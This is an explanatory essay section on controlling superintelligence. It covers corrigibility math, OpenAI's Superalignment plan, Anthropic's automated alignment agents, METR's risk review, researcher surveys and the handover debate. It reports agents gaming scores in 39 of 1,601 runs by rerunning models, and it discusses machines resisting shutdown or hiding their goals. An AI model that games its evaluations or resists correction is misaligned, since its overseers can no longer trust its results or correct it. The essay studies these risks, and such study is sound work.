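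Amodei also worries that a dictator or a company could use a country of geniuses to dominate the world. Successful alignment would make this easier, because an obedient system is more useful to a tyrant than an unreliable one. This is one reason some researchers, including Nielsen, question whether alignment is the right goal. Tyrants have always needed soldiers and officials, who sometimes refuse orders, such as to fire on a crowd, but one person might control an entire army of perfectly obedient machines.

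### Who accepts which proposition

The table uses statements from 2025 or 2026 for every holder except Andreessen. His are from 2023, although his firm reissued the recording this year. A dash means the holder's argument does not depend on the proposition or does not address it.

| Holder | Superintelligence may come soon | AI may seize power | People may lose influence by degrees | Catastrophic misuse is a serious risk | People can keep AI under control | Delay is the greater danger |
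|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, October 2026 | No | No | – | – | Yes, with safety standards | Opposes a slowdown |
| Amodei, January 2026 | Yes | Possibly | Partly, through economic disruption | Yes | Yes, with effort and new laws | No |
| Andreessen, 2023 | – | No | No | Yes, but existing laws can deal with it | Yes | Yes |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Possibly | Almost certainly, with present methods | – | – | Not with present methods | No |
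| *Gradual Disempowerment*, 2025 | – | – | Yes | – | Not by aligning each system alone | No |
| Bengio, September 2026 | Possibly | Yes | – | Yes | Yes, if developers build it differently | No |

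## Control of superintelligence as a research goal

Marc Andreessen thinks people control AI because they own it, while Yoshua Bengio thinks they could control it if developers built it differently. They use the same word but do not mean the same thing. Researchers who want to control superintelligence may have any of three aims:

- People can correct or stop the system.
- The system has such good goals that nobody needs to correct it.
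- People keep political authority, which means that they decide how their society works and can change their minds.

In the strict sense, control means the ability to correct or stop a system, while alignment concerns whether its goals are good. Political authority is separate from both. If a hospital uses a machine to set drug doses, a nurse who can override it has control of it, but the public has political authority only if voters can have such machines removed from hospitals.

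Research can achieve one of these aims without achieving another, and the aims can even conflict. Suppose a dictator owns a superintelligent system that obeys every order and shuts down when told to. The dictator has sole and complete control of the system, and it is aligned in the sense that it does what its user intends. But it does not do what is good for people, and everyone else has lost political authority. Researchers could protect the public by building a system that refused to obey tyrants. But then its owner could not fully correct it, and if it was wrong about who was a tyrant, perhaps nobody could.

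People can also lose control of a system that never disobeys. Nielsen thinks it would be hard to "turn off" Facebook or X if they proved bad for society, because society has grown around them and powerful interests want to keep them. Shutting down a superintelligent system that ran a country's hospitals and food deliveries would be harder still, because patients would die within hours. To keep political authority, people would need to be able to change how the system works without stopping it, since a shutdown would do too much harm for them to order one. Parliaments regulate the electricity grid and engineers rebuild it piece by piece, for example, even though no modern country can do without it.

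### Bostrom's and Russell's proposals

In his 2014 book, Bostrom compared controlling a superintelligence to getting a hired manager to act in the owner's interest. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) summarizes the two classes into which he divided the possible solutions. Capability control limits what a system can do, for example by isolating it or giving it inferior hardware. Motivation selection shapes what it tries to do. Developers might write ethical rules into the system, teach it to keep its ambitions small, give it a procedure for working out better rules than they could write, or enhance a mind that is already benign, such as a human one.

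Bostrom found weaknesses in all of these. A system told to maximize happiness might destroy life on earth and run simulations of happy thoughts instead, because they would produce happiness more efficiently. One that worked for rewards might not trust people to provide them. Complete isolation would be safer, but an isolated system could not cure anyone, and even answering a question would affect the world. Bostrom therefore regarded capability control as a temporary help at best. Neither class of methods has much to do with political authority, since a dictator could use all of them.

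Stuart Russell proposed a motivation that would make a system accept correction. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he criticized the usual practice of giving a machine a fixed objective, because people always leave something out. His alternative has three principles:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At first, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
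3. Human behavior is the ultimate source of information about them.

A simplified example shows why uncertainty might help. Suppose that a machine thinks a plan has a 60 percent chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. If it goes ahead at once, the expected result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2.

If it first gives a person the chance to switch it off, and that person can tell a good plan from a bad one, the harm never happens. The expected result is then

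0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Russell argues that a machine has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, because it cannot achieve its goal once someone has turned it off. His proposed solution is a machine that serves its own objective better by leaving the off switch alone.

But people also misjudge plans. Let p be the machine's confidence that the plan is good, and e the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. Going ahead is worth 20p − 10 and deferring is worth 10p − 10e, so a machine that would otherwise go ahead should defer only if

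e < 1 − p.

The machine has a reason to accept correction only while it estimates that the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. If it is 99 percent sure, it will defer only to someone who errs less than once in a hundred cases. This does no harm when the confidence is justified, since a machine that knows what people want needs little correction. The dangerous case is a machine that is confident but mistaken, because it would be the least likely to accept correction.

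The proposal also depends on inferring preferences from behavior, which is difficult when people act against their own preferences, as smokers who wish they didn't smoke do. People also want incompatible things, so the machine would need some way to weigh one person's preferences against another's. How to do that is a political question, and being uncertain about the answer does not resolve it. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell objected on more basic grounds. She thought a machine with general intelligence would have common sense and social values anyway, and so would not need Russell's principles.

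AI companies have adopted something close to Russell's third principle, though they have not built machines to his design. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and developers train the model to produce more answers like the ones rated highly. This works only if the raters can tell a good answer from a bad one.

### OpenAI's Superalignment team

In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), OpenAI announced a team to prepare for the point at which human raters can no longer reliably evaluate AI systems. The team's goal was to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, gave the deadline as mid-2027 in the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). OpenAI admitted that it had no solution yet and promised the team 20 percent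 of the computing power it had secured by then.

OpenAI planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, check it thoroughly, and then run it on a vast scale to align more powerful systems. As part of the checks, the team would deliberately train some misaligned models to see whether its methods detected them. I. J. Good had hoped that the first ultraintelligent machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. OpenAI's plan is more cautious, because the advice would come first from a machine whose work people could still check. But people would understand less of the work with each new generation, and would have to trust that the earlier generations had checked it properly.

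OpenAI said it would count the problem of controlling superintelligence as solved when its evidence and arguments had convinced researchers in machine learning and safety. This is an odd standard for an engineering problem, since experts can agree and be wrong, but it is hard to think of a better one because nobody can safely test a solution by building a superintelligent system and watching what it does.

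The team's best-known experiment used a weak AI model in place of the human supervisor and a strong model in place of the superintelligence. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proceeded as follows:

1. They trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, mistakes included.
2. They trained a much larger model on those labels.
3. They trained the same larger model on the correct answers instead, to find out how well it could do.

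They then calculated the "performance gap recovered",

PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

where W is the weak model's score, S is the strong model's score after learning from the weak one, and C is the strong model's score after learning from the correct answers. If the weak model gets 60 percent right, and the strong model gets 75 percent with weak labels and 90 percent with correct ones, half of the gap has been recovered. A strong model that did no better than its teacher would recover none of it.

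When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between the two models on language tasks. The stronger model can outperform the weaker one because it has already learned a great deal from its earlier training, and the labels mainly have to show it which task to do. When the researchers also rewarded GPT-4 for being confident in its own predictions, it recovered nearly 80 percent of the gap. The results were much worse at predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, the task most like the training that companies actually use. Burns and colleagues concluded that human feedback alone would probably work poorly on superhuman models.

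They also acknowledged that their experiment differed from the real problem. The strong model had already read a great deal of human writing about these tasks, so good performance was familiar to it, and superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out. A superhuman model would also know human errors well, and might learn to say what people would believe. More importantly for control, the experiment tested whether a model could work out the right answer from bad instructions, and a model that hid its real goals could do that perfectly and still be dangerous. An average score is also a poor measure of safety if one bad decision could be irreversible.

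The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike left, and OpenAI told the roughly 25 remaining members that it was disbanding the team and reassigning them. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites six people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never received anything close to 20 percent and that managers routinely turned down its requests for more. The sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not comment, but Leike had complained publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute" and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, replied that safety work had to keep up with the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing the models under development than on theories about future ones.

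One of Kahn's sources said nobody had ever explained how to calculate the 20 percent, so most of it might not have been provided until the fourth year. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because it covered a share of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If that power doubled every year, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be 1.25 percent of the total by 2027. The episode is good evidence about OpenAI's priorities, but not about whether superintelligence can be controlled.

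### The aim in 2026

OpenAI's deadline is now about seven months away. Leike joined Anthropic, where researchers have tried out parts of the old plan. In the post *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues, including Leike, describe having AI agents work on the same weak-to-strong problem. On a set of chat data, nine agents in parallel recovered 97 percent of the gap after a combined 800 hours. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000. The agents could improve so quickly partly because every attempt got a score. Researchers trying to align a superintelligent system would have no set of correct answers to score it against.

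In August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, extended this to ten kinds of misbehavior in small open models, including deception, flattery and seeking power. Agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, trained the model for about half an hour on a single chip, looked at the scores and tried again. According to Anthropic, the agents' methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. The best methods also helped on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

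Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas and gave them up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures for which the researchers made proposals. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas performed and could not revise them. The agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck inflates it. In its announcement, Anthropic said the agents closed 85 percent of the gap on deception and people closed 20 percent, but the 20 percent is the average of six proposals. The agents' best method was only 20 percent better than the best human one.

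The improvements may also have made the models worse at following instructions. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a drop of about 11 points. With the reported methods, scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. These drops were within the margin of error, and some may be noise. If they are real, the models became more honest or harder to misuse without necessarily becoming easier to direct.

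A smaller trial came closer to OpenAI's plan of using one generation of AI to align the next. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours improving the behavior of an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 and closed 65 percent of the gap. Anthropic's own, much more extensive training had closed 72 percent. This is an impressive result for some 2,400 training examples, but Opus 4.8 is only slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to its 156 on the capability index that Chen and colleagues used. The difference in capability between people and a superintelligent system would presumably be much greater.

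The agents tried to cheat in 39 of 1,601 cases, mostly by running the same model again in the hope of a lucky score. Chen and colleagues reported no methods that came from these attempts, but they warn that an AI researcher that pursued high scores more aggressively might tamper with the tests. Their other main worry is failures that are too rare or too new for anyone to have measured, because without a test the agents have no score to improve. The formal version of the paper has a more careful title, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized".

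In October, METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July, up from "very low" in February. METR's best guess was that the new rating was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because safeguards or alignment training would prevent one. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. In *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR had also criticized an earlier Anthropic report for not adequately supporting its conclusion.

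METR found that the evidence cannot rule out that alignment training has failed, though it did not find that the training fails. If METR is right, people are protected from today's models mainly by the models' limited abilities, which AI companies are working hard to improve. That protection disappears as models become more capable, and it would not exist with a superintelligent system.

### Whether mathematics rules out control

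Alfonseca and colleagues argue that people could never be sure of containing a superintelligent system, however good their methods became. Their proof borrows a result of Alan Turing's from 1936, that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. It goes as follows:

1. Suppose that there is a checking program that can always tell whether running a given program would harm people.
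2. Take any program T and any input. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, in isolation, and then does something harmful if T ever stops.
3. The new program harms people if T stops, and otherwise does not.
4. By examining the new program, the checker would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. Turing proved that no program can do this in every case, so the checker cannot exist.

To apply this to superintelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues assume that a superintelligent system can run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. Checking the system would then mean checking every program it might run, and they conclude that "the containment problem is incomputable".

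The Max Planck Society, where two of the researchers worked, titled its press release *We wouldn't be able to control superintelligent machines*, a claim that goes well beyond the theorem. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), by researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains that the proof concerns arbitrary programs, while engineers build particular ones. A program that prints "I am not dangerous" and then stops is easy to predict. Similarly, no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement, but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Developers could also design an AI system not to run arbitrary programs, which would make the added assumption false.

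The proof rules out a checker that gives the right answer about every program. It does not rule out a more cautious checker that approves a program only if it can prove the program is harmless. Such a checker would reject many harmless programs but never approve a dangerous one. Whether it would approve anything useful is an engineering question that Turing's theorem does not settle.

Alfonseca and colleagues show how hard such problems are with the example of "busy beavers", tiny theoretical computers that write as much as possible before they stop. No general procedure can identify them. When the paper appeared, about 40 machines with only five internal states seemed to run forever, though nobody could prove it. In 2024 an online group of professionals and amateurs settled every remaining case of that size by studying the machines individually and in families, so the example is now also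 a good illustration of the opposing point, that particular cases can be solved without a general procedure.

Alfonseca and colleagues accept that approximate methods might reduce the chance of error to any level above zero. They also note that people open phone apps even though nobody can prove that doing so will not start a nuclear war. They doubt that formal verification, which proves that software meets a specification, could handle a system that deals with epidemics or poverty, because such proofs work only for restricted programs and inputs.

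This practical doubt is more serious than the theorem, and it would remain even if Turing had been wrong. To prove that a system is harmless, someone first has to define harm precisely enough for a computer, and nobody knows how to do that for a system that gives medical advice or negotiates treaties. Today's models are also very poorly suited to proof, because no engineer wrote the numbers they consist of. CSER does not claim that AI will be easy to predict in practice.

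### Nielsen's objection that power is the danger

Michael Nielsen thinks that even successful control would miss the point. His argument in *ASI existential risk* runs roughly as follows:

1. A superintelligent system would greatly speed up the discovery of how the world works.
2. Deep knowledge can be used for good or harm. Quantum mechanics helped to produce modern medicine and materials, but also nuclear weapons.
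3. Some undiscovered technology may be a "recipe for ruin", something cheap and easy to make that could kill most of humanity.
4. If one company's system refuses to reveal such a recipe, people can remove the restraints from another system or build one without them.
5. Alignment makes AI more useful and more acceptable to the public, so companies develop superintelligence sooner.
6. Work on alignment therefore brings the danger closer without removing it.

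The third step is a version of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, and nobody knows whether it is true. Nielsen's best reply to people who feel that immense destruction cannot be cheap is the example of fire, which one person can start for nothing. The United States spent about $273 billion on fire protection in 2014 and still had $55 billion in fire losses. People have had thousands of years to learn how to protect buildings from fire, but they might have only a few years to prepare for a new discovery.

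Nielsen supports the fifth step with the history of training AI with human feedback. Researchers worried about safety, including Paul Christiano, developed the technique to make AI systems do what people want. It then made ChatGPT polite enough for a mass market, and ChatGPT's success helped start an expensive race. Nielsen believes that many people who work on alignment at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction, or something about as bad, more likely, though he says he has never hoped so desperately to be wrong.

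He doesn't want anyone to build misaligned superintelligence, and accepts that a safe world would need aligned systems. He compares alignment to arm strength, which a swimmer needs for the Olympics but can also train while neglecting everything else. Companies will pay for alignment because customers want well-behaved products, so he thinks anyone choosing a career would do more good working on something else. He recommends asking whether a piece of work makes AI companies more powerful or strengthens governments and defenses in the rest of society.

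One reply, which Nielsen attributes to Steven Byrnes, is that if a single superintelligent system ends up dominating the world, its goals will decide everything, so alignment is the right priority. Nielsen answers that plenty of people would work on alignment even without more volunteers, and that alignment work so far has probably hastened such an outcome.

If companies supply alignment research as readily as this answer implies, it is hard to see why OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get computing power. Customers will pay for a chatbot that follows instructions today, but they have no immediate use for research on whether a future system might conceal its goals. Nielsen's objection is therefore strongest against alignment work that improves a product, and weaker against work that could delay its release. The distinction is not sharp, though, because a method that let weak supervisors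 train strong models would be valuable to any AI company, as Burns and colleagues said.

Nielsen also gives no estimate of how much alignment work speeds things up, and his conclusion depends on that. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance that a superintelligent system will seize power and, if it doesn't, a 10 percent chance that people will destroy themselves with its discoveries. Humanity then has a 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 percent chance of surviving both. If alignment research halves the first danger but leaves less time to prepare for the second, it is still worthwhile as long as the chance of self-destruction stays below

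1 − 0.81 / 0.95 ≈ 14.7 percent.

Nielsen's argument should persuade readers who think a takeover is very unlikely, because alignment then has little to prevent, but not readers who share Yudkowsky's fears, because in their view nobody would survive long enough to misuse the discoveries.

People can sometimes choose not to pursue a recipe for ruin. Nielsen mentions the biologists who publicly gave up work on mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, after concluding that immune systems might not recognize them. That worked because only a few specialists knew how to begin. If superintelligent AI gave millions of people the same ability, stopping dangerous people from using it would be a task for police and governments rather than alignment researchers.

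### Whether people should hand over decisions

Some people doubt that humans should keep control at all once AI is wiser than they are. Mills (2026), in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, describes the reasoning:

1. AI will one day be demonstrably better than any person at curing diseases and preventing disasters.
2. People who insist on making these decisions themselves will then cause deaths that AI would have prevented.
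3. Refusing to hand over control will therefore be irrational, or even unethical.

Mills of Axios reported on November 25 that some Anthropic employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Dean Ball of OpenAI told her that the view was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, not all of whom welcome the prospect. Supporters compare this to self-driving cars, saying that people should drive much less once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers.

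Leaders of rival companies had already spoken against handing control to AI, without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who heads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman called a gradual handover a "terrible idea" at a conference in November (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). Mills connected the idea with Dario Amodei, who had said in February that society would want AI to take over decisions on which lives and safety depend. She also reported him saying that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

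Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", and that a society should not give up self-determination even for greater efficiency or security. He said Axios had confused AI governing society with AI completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) notes that he did not address his earlier remarks. Axios stood by its report, which had included Anthropic's statement that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

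The distinction between governing and completing a task is sound in clear cases. A passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and most people can agree that fewer deaths per mile is better. Nobody has a comparable measure for a tax system or a foreign policy, so statistics could not show that AI was better at these, as they might for driving. Even if they could, voters might reasonably prefer to make these decisions themselves and accept more mistakes.

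Deciding who qualifies for disability benefits and setting interest rates are each tasks, but a system that did both would be governing. Democracies already let unelected central bankers set interest rates without giving up political authority, because a parliament can change the law. This suggests that people should be most wary of handing over decisions they could not later take back. Even a democratic vote to give AI permanent authority would bind everyone born afterwards.

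Amodei also accused other chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning", because they praise human control but build much the same products as everyone else. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, agreed with him. The criticism is fair, since all these companies sell software that takes over work from people, but it applies to Anthropic too. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro quotes, fears a handover that nobody ever proposes, in which finance, politics and science become too complicated to follow and people end up depending on systems they don't understand.

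Amodei named several cases in which automation may have to slow down or stop, including when AI develops the next generation of AI without adequate human supervision. AI has already begun to take over some of the development work. The Straits Times reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code in September and is speeding up the development of the next model.

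## What surveys of AI researchers and the public show

The executives who argue about handing decisions to AI run a few companies, and most AI researchers may not share their views. Pollsters have been asking researchers about powerful AI for more than fifty years. In a poll published in 1973, the British AI pioneer Donald Michie asked 67 British and American computer scientists about the risk that intelligent machines would take over human affairs. Of those who answered, about half called the risk negligible and most of the rest called it substantial.

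### Müller and Bostrom's poll

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) describe a poll they ran in 2012 and 2013 about "high-level machine intelligence". They defined this as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. They invited 549 people from four groups, and 170 (31 percent) replied.

| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50 percent chance | Average probability of an existential catastrophe |
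|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 18% |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 | 2050 | 6% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 18% |

The respondents then assumed such a machine existed. The median respondent saw a 10 percent chance that machines would greatly surpass people in most professions within two years, and a 75 percent chance within thirty. On average, they gave a 52 percent chance of a good or extremely good long-run effect on humanity and a 31 percent chance of a bad or extremely bad one.

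These totals depend heavily on who was asked. The first two groups, which supplied 115 of the 170 replies, had attended conferences that Müller or Bostrom organized or hosted. Excluding respondents from the conferences on general intelligence would have lowered the average probability of a catastrophe from 18 percent to about 12 percent.

Some skeptics also refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a famous critic of AI, wrote back that he "wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom emailed 28 of the people who had not replied and pressed them to respond, but only three did. Those three did not consistently expect later dates than the other respondents, but three people are too few to show much about the other 379 or so who never answered.

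### Etzioni's poll and its two headlines

Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI thought the press exaggerated the danger, and he objected that Bostrom relied on surveys like this one. In 2016 he asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who are senior researchers, when they thought superintelligence would arrive. Eighty replied, a response rate of 41 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey*.

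| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* under a headline saying that the experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is "beyond the foreseeable horizon". The last two answers, which made up 92.5 percent of the replies, fall into that category.

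In *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Etzioni had never asked anyone about a threat. They pointed out that his headline could equally have been that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. His total and theirs both include the 67.5 percent who chose "more than 25 years", whom Etzioni grouped with those who said "never" and Dafoe and Russell grouped with those who expected superintelligence sooner.

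Stuart Russell, one of the best-known people worried about AI, was among the 67.5 percent whom Etzioni cited as evidence that experts were not worried. Etzioni grouped fellows by when they expected superintelligence, regardless of whether they expected it to do harm or good, so a fellow who expected it to kill everyone in 2045 would also have counted as unworried.

The two polls are largely consistent on dates. The most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a median date of 2050 for machines that only match a typical person, so most of them would presumably also have chosen "more than 25 years" for superintelligence. Dafoe and Russell add that more than half of these authors saw at least a 15 percent chance that the effect on humanity would be bad or extremely bad, a question Etzioni's poll did not ask. However, only 29 of the 100 authors replied, so "more than half" could be as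 few as 15 people.

In his published response, Etzioni apologized for quoting an anonymous researcher who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump. He did not dispute that his poll lacked a question about danger.

### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has led a series of larger surveys. For the 2023 survey, her team invited about 20,000 people, everyone they could contact who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals. In the invitation, the team described the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid respondents $50 each. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the results and compares them with those from 2016 and 2022.

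| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replies | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 22% | 17% | 15% |
| Even chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Even chance that machines can do every job better and more cheaply than people | 2136 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Median probability of an extremely good outcome | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction | 5% | 5% | 5% |
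| Want society to give AI safety research higher priority | 49% | 68% | 70% |

AI researchers' expected date for machines that can do every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the autumn 2023 survey, the first since ChatGPT came out. The 2023 respondents still misjudged what would come first. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports that they expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it could solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, but AI has since solved several such problems.

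Many researchers think both very good and very bad outcomes are possible. In 2023, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but almost half of these optimists saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely bad one. Among the pessimists, 59 percent saw at least a 5 percent chance of an extremely good one.

The 2023 survey also asked how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems would have each of eleven traits in 2043. Respondents gave ten of the traits roughly even odds or better. The exception was taking actions to attain power, the trait that matters most to the takeover argument.

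Some AI researchers, then, have considered the danger and do not dismiss it. Whether they take it seriously enough is harder to say. Scott Alexander pointed out a tension in the 2016 results on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex. Respondents had read a summary of Russell's argument that an advanced AI would give people exactly what they asked for instead of what they wanted. Seventy percent thought this was at least a moderately important problem, but only 5 percent ranked it among the most important in the field, and 63 percent thought working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems. Alexander compared them to people who agree that the poor need food more than they themselves need luxuries, but keep buying luxuries.

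If he is right, many researchers suffered a failure of nerve in Clarke's sense. A more charitable explanation is that they may believe the problem is important but that nobody can make much progress on it yet, which was Michael Littman's point about airbags. In 2023, 54 percent of respondents called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, up from 39 percent in 2016, but respondents still did not generally think it was more valuable to work on than other problems.

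Researchers in 2023 were also divided over how fast AI should advance. When asked what pace over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35 percent chose slower progress, 39 percent faster and 27 percent the current speed. Sandle (2026) reports in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Researchers may have changed their minds since 2023, but the two surveys asked different questions, so the size of any change is uncertain.

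Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also pay for work on reducing AI risk, funded the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Grace defends the surveys' methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*, writing that much of the money went to respondents to attract people with no special interest in the subject. Only about 10 percent of the 2023 respondents said the social effects of smarter-than-human machines had particularly interested them. Those who had given the subject little or no thought also put the risk of extinction or something similar at a median of 5 percent, so enthusiasts cannot have produced that figure.

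This is a good answer to the charge that worried people flooded the survey, but it is weaker evidence about people who share Dreyfus's contempt for such questionnaires. In 2024 the team asked people who declined to explain why. Of the 12 who answered, two objected to the effects they expected such research to have, such as drawing attention away from present risks and toward distant ones. Twelve answers are far too few to show how common this attitude is. Grace had not yet published the results of the 2024 survey when she wrote the FAQ in October 2025.

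### Means and medians

Suppose that five researchers put the chance that AI will destroy humanity at 0, 1, 5, 10 and 65 percent. The median is the middle answer, 5 percent. The mean is

(0 + 1 + 5 + 10 + 65) / 5 = 16.2 percent.

If the most worried researcher had said 15 percent instead of 65, the mean would have dropped to 6.2 percent and the median would have stayed the same.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) notes that 1,321 of the researchers surveyed in 2023 answered a question about the chance of AI causing extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. Their median estimate was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent. One newspaper could accurately report that the typical researcher sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and another that researchers on average see a 16 percent chance.

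The median better describes a researcher in the middle of the field. The mean is more useful to someone who doesn't know which researchers to trust, because it is the average estimate they would get by picking a researcher at random. Reports that compare the mean from one year with the median from another can create a false trend. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 to 9 percent, while the median stayed at 5 percent.

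Dates are even more sensitive to how answers are summarized. In Müller and Bostrom's poll, the median year for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040, but the mean was 2081. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 but none in the past, so no early answer could offset a very late one. A single answer of 5000 would have moved the mean by about 18 years. Müller and Bostrom also left out anyone who answered "never", which 28 people did when asked for the year with a 90 percent chance. A mean can't include those answers, but a median can if they are counted as later than all the others, which would have made the reported median of 2075 for that question later.

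### How wording changes the answers

Grace and her colleagues worded their questions on several subjects in more than one way and gave each version to a random part of the sample. Large differences between the answers to different versions are therefore probably due to the wording.

The largest difference is between forecasts for tasks and forecasts for jobs. In 2023 respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task by 2047, but every job only by 2116, almost seventy years later. Yet a job consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The survey's designers do not know why the forecasts differ. Before the question about all jobs, respondents had to think about particular ones, such as surgeon, and name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps thinking about particular jobs made full automation seem further away.

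The researchers asked some respondents how many years it would take until the chance reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. They asked others for the chance at fixed times, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. For machines that can do every task, the first group's answers reached a 50 percent chance after 17 years and the second group's after 34. The published date of 2047 combines both groups. Because each respondent gave only three points, the researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves and found the year in which the average reached 50 percent. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgment calls.

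The survey used three versions of its question about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

| What respondents gave the probability of | Median | Share who answered at least 10 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Advances in AI cause it | 5% | 47% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 10% | 51% |
| Advances in AI cause it within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

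Loss of control is only one way advances in AI could cause such a catastrophe, so it cannot be more likely than the catastrophe itself. Yet the median probability respondents gave for it was twice as high. People often find a specific story more believable than the broader category it belongs to. But the doubling exaggerates how much the answers differed, because most people answer such questions in round numbers. The share of respondents answering 10 percent or higher only had to rise by four percentage points to move the median from 5 to 10 percent.

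A separate study of college graduates found a much larger effect. Their estimates of existential risks from AI were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the researchers first mentioned some unlikely events, such as being killed by lightning, and asked for answers in the form "1 in X". People who say 5 percent may therefore mean a tiny probability. Grace doubts this, because someone who thought the chance was one in a million and wanted a whole number would choose 0 or 1 percent. She also notes that the researchers in her survey who had thought most about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Her reply makes it unlikely that typing errors or a dislike of decimals explain the 5 percent, but it doesn't show that respondents had a definite probability in mind before taking the survey.

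Newspapers often shorten the survey question to "human extinction", although it also covers permanent disempowerment. AI Impacts concedes that the shortened version can mislead, since some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind.

### Field's survey of why experts disagree

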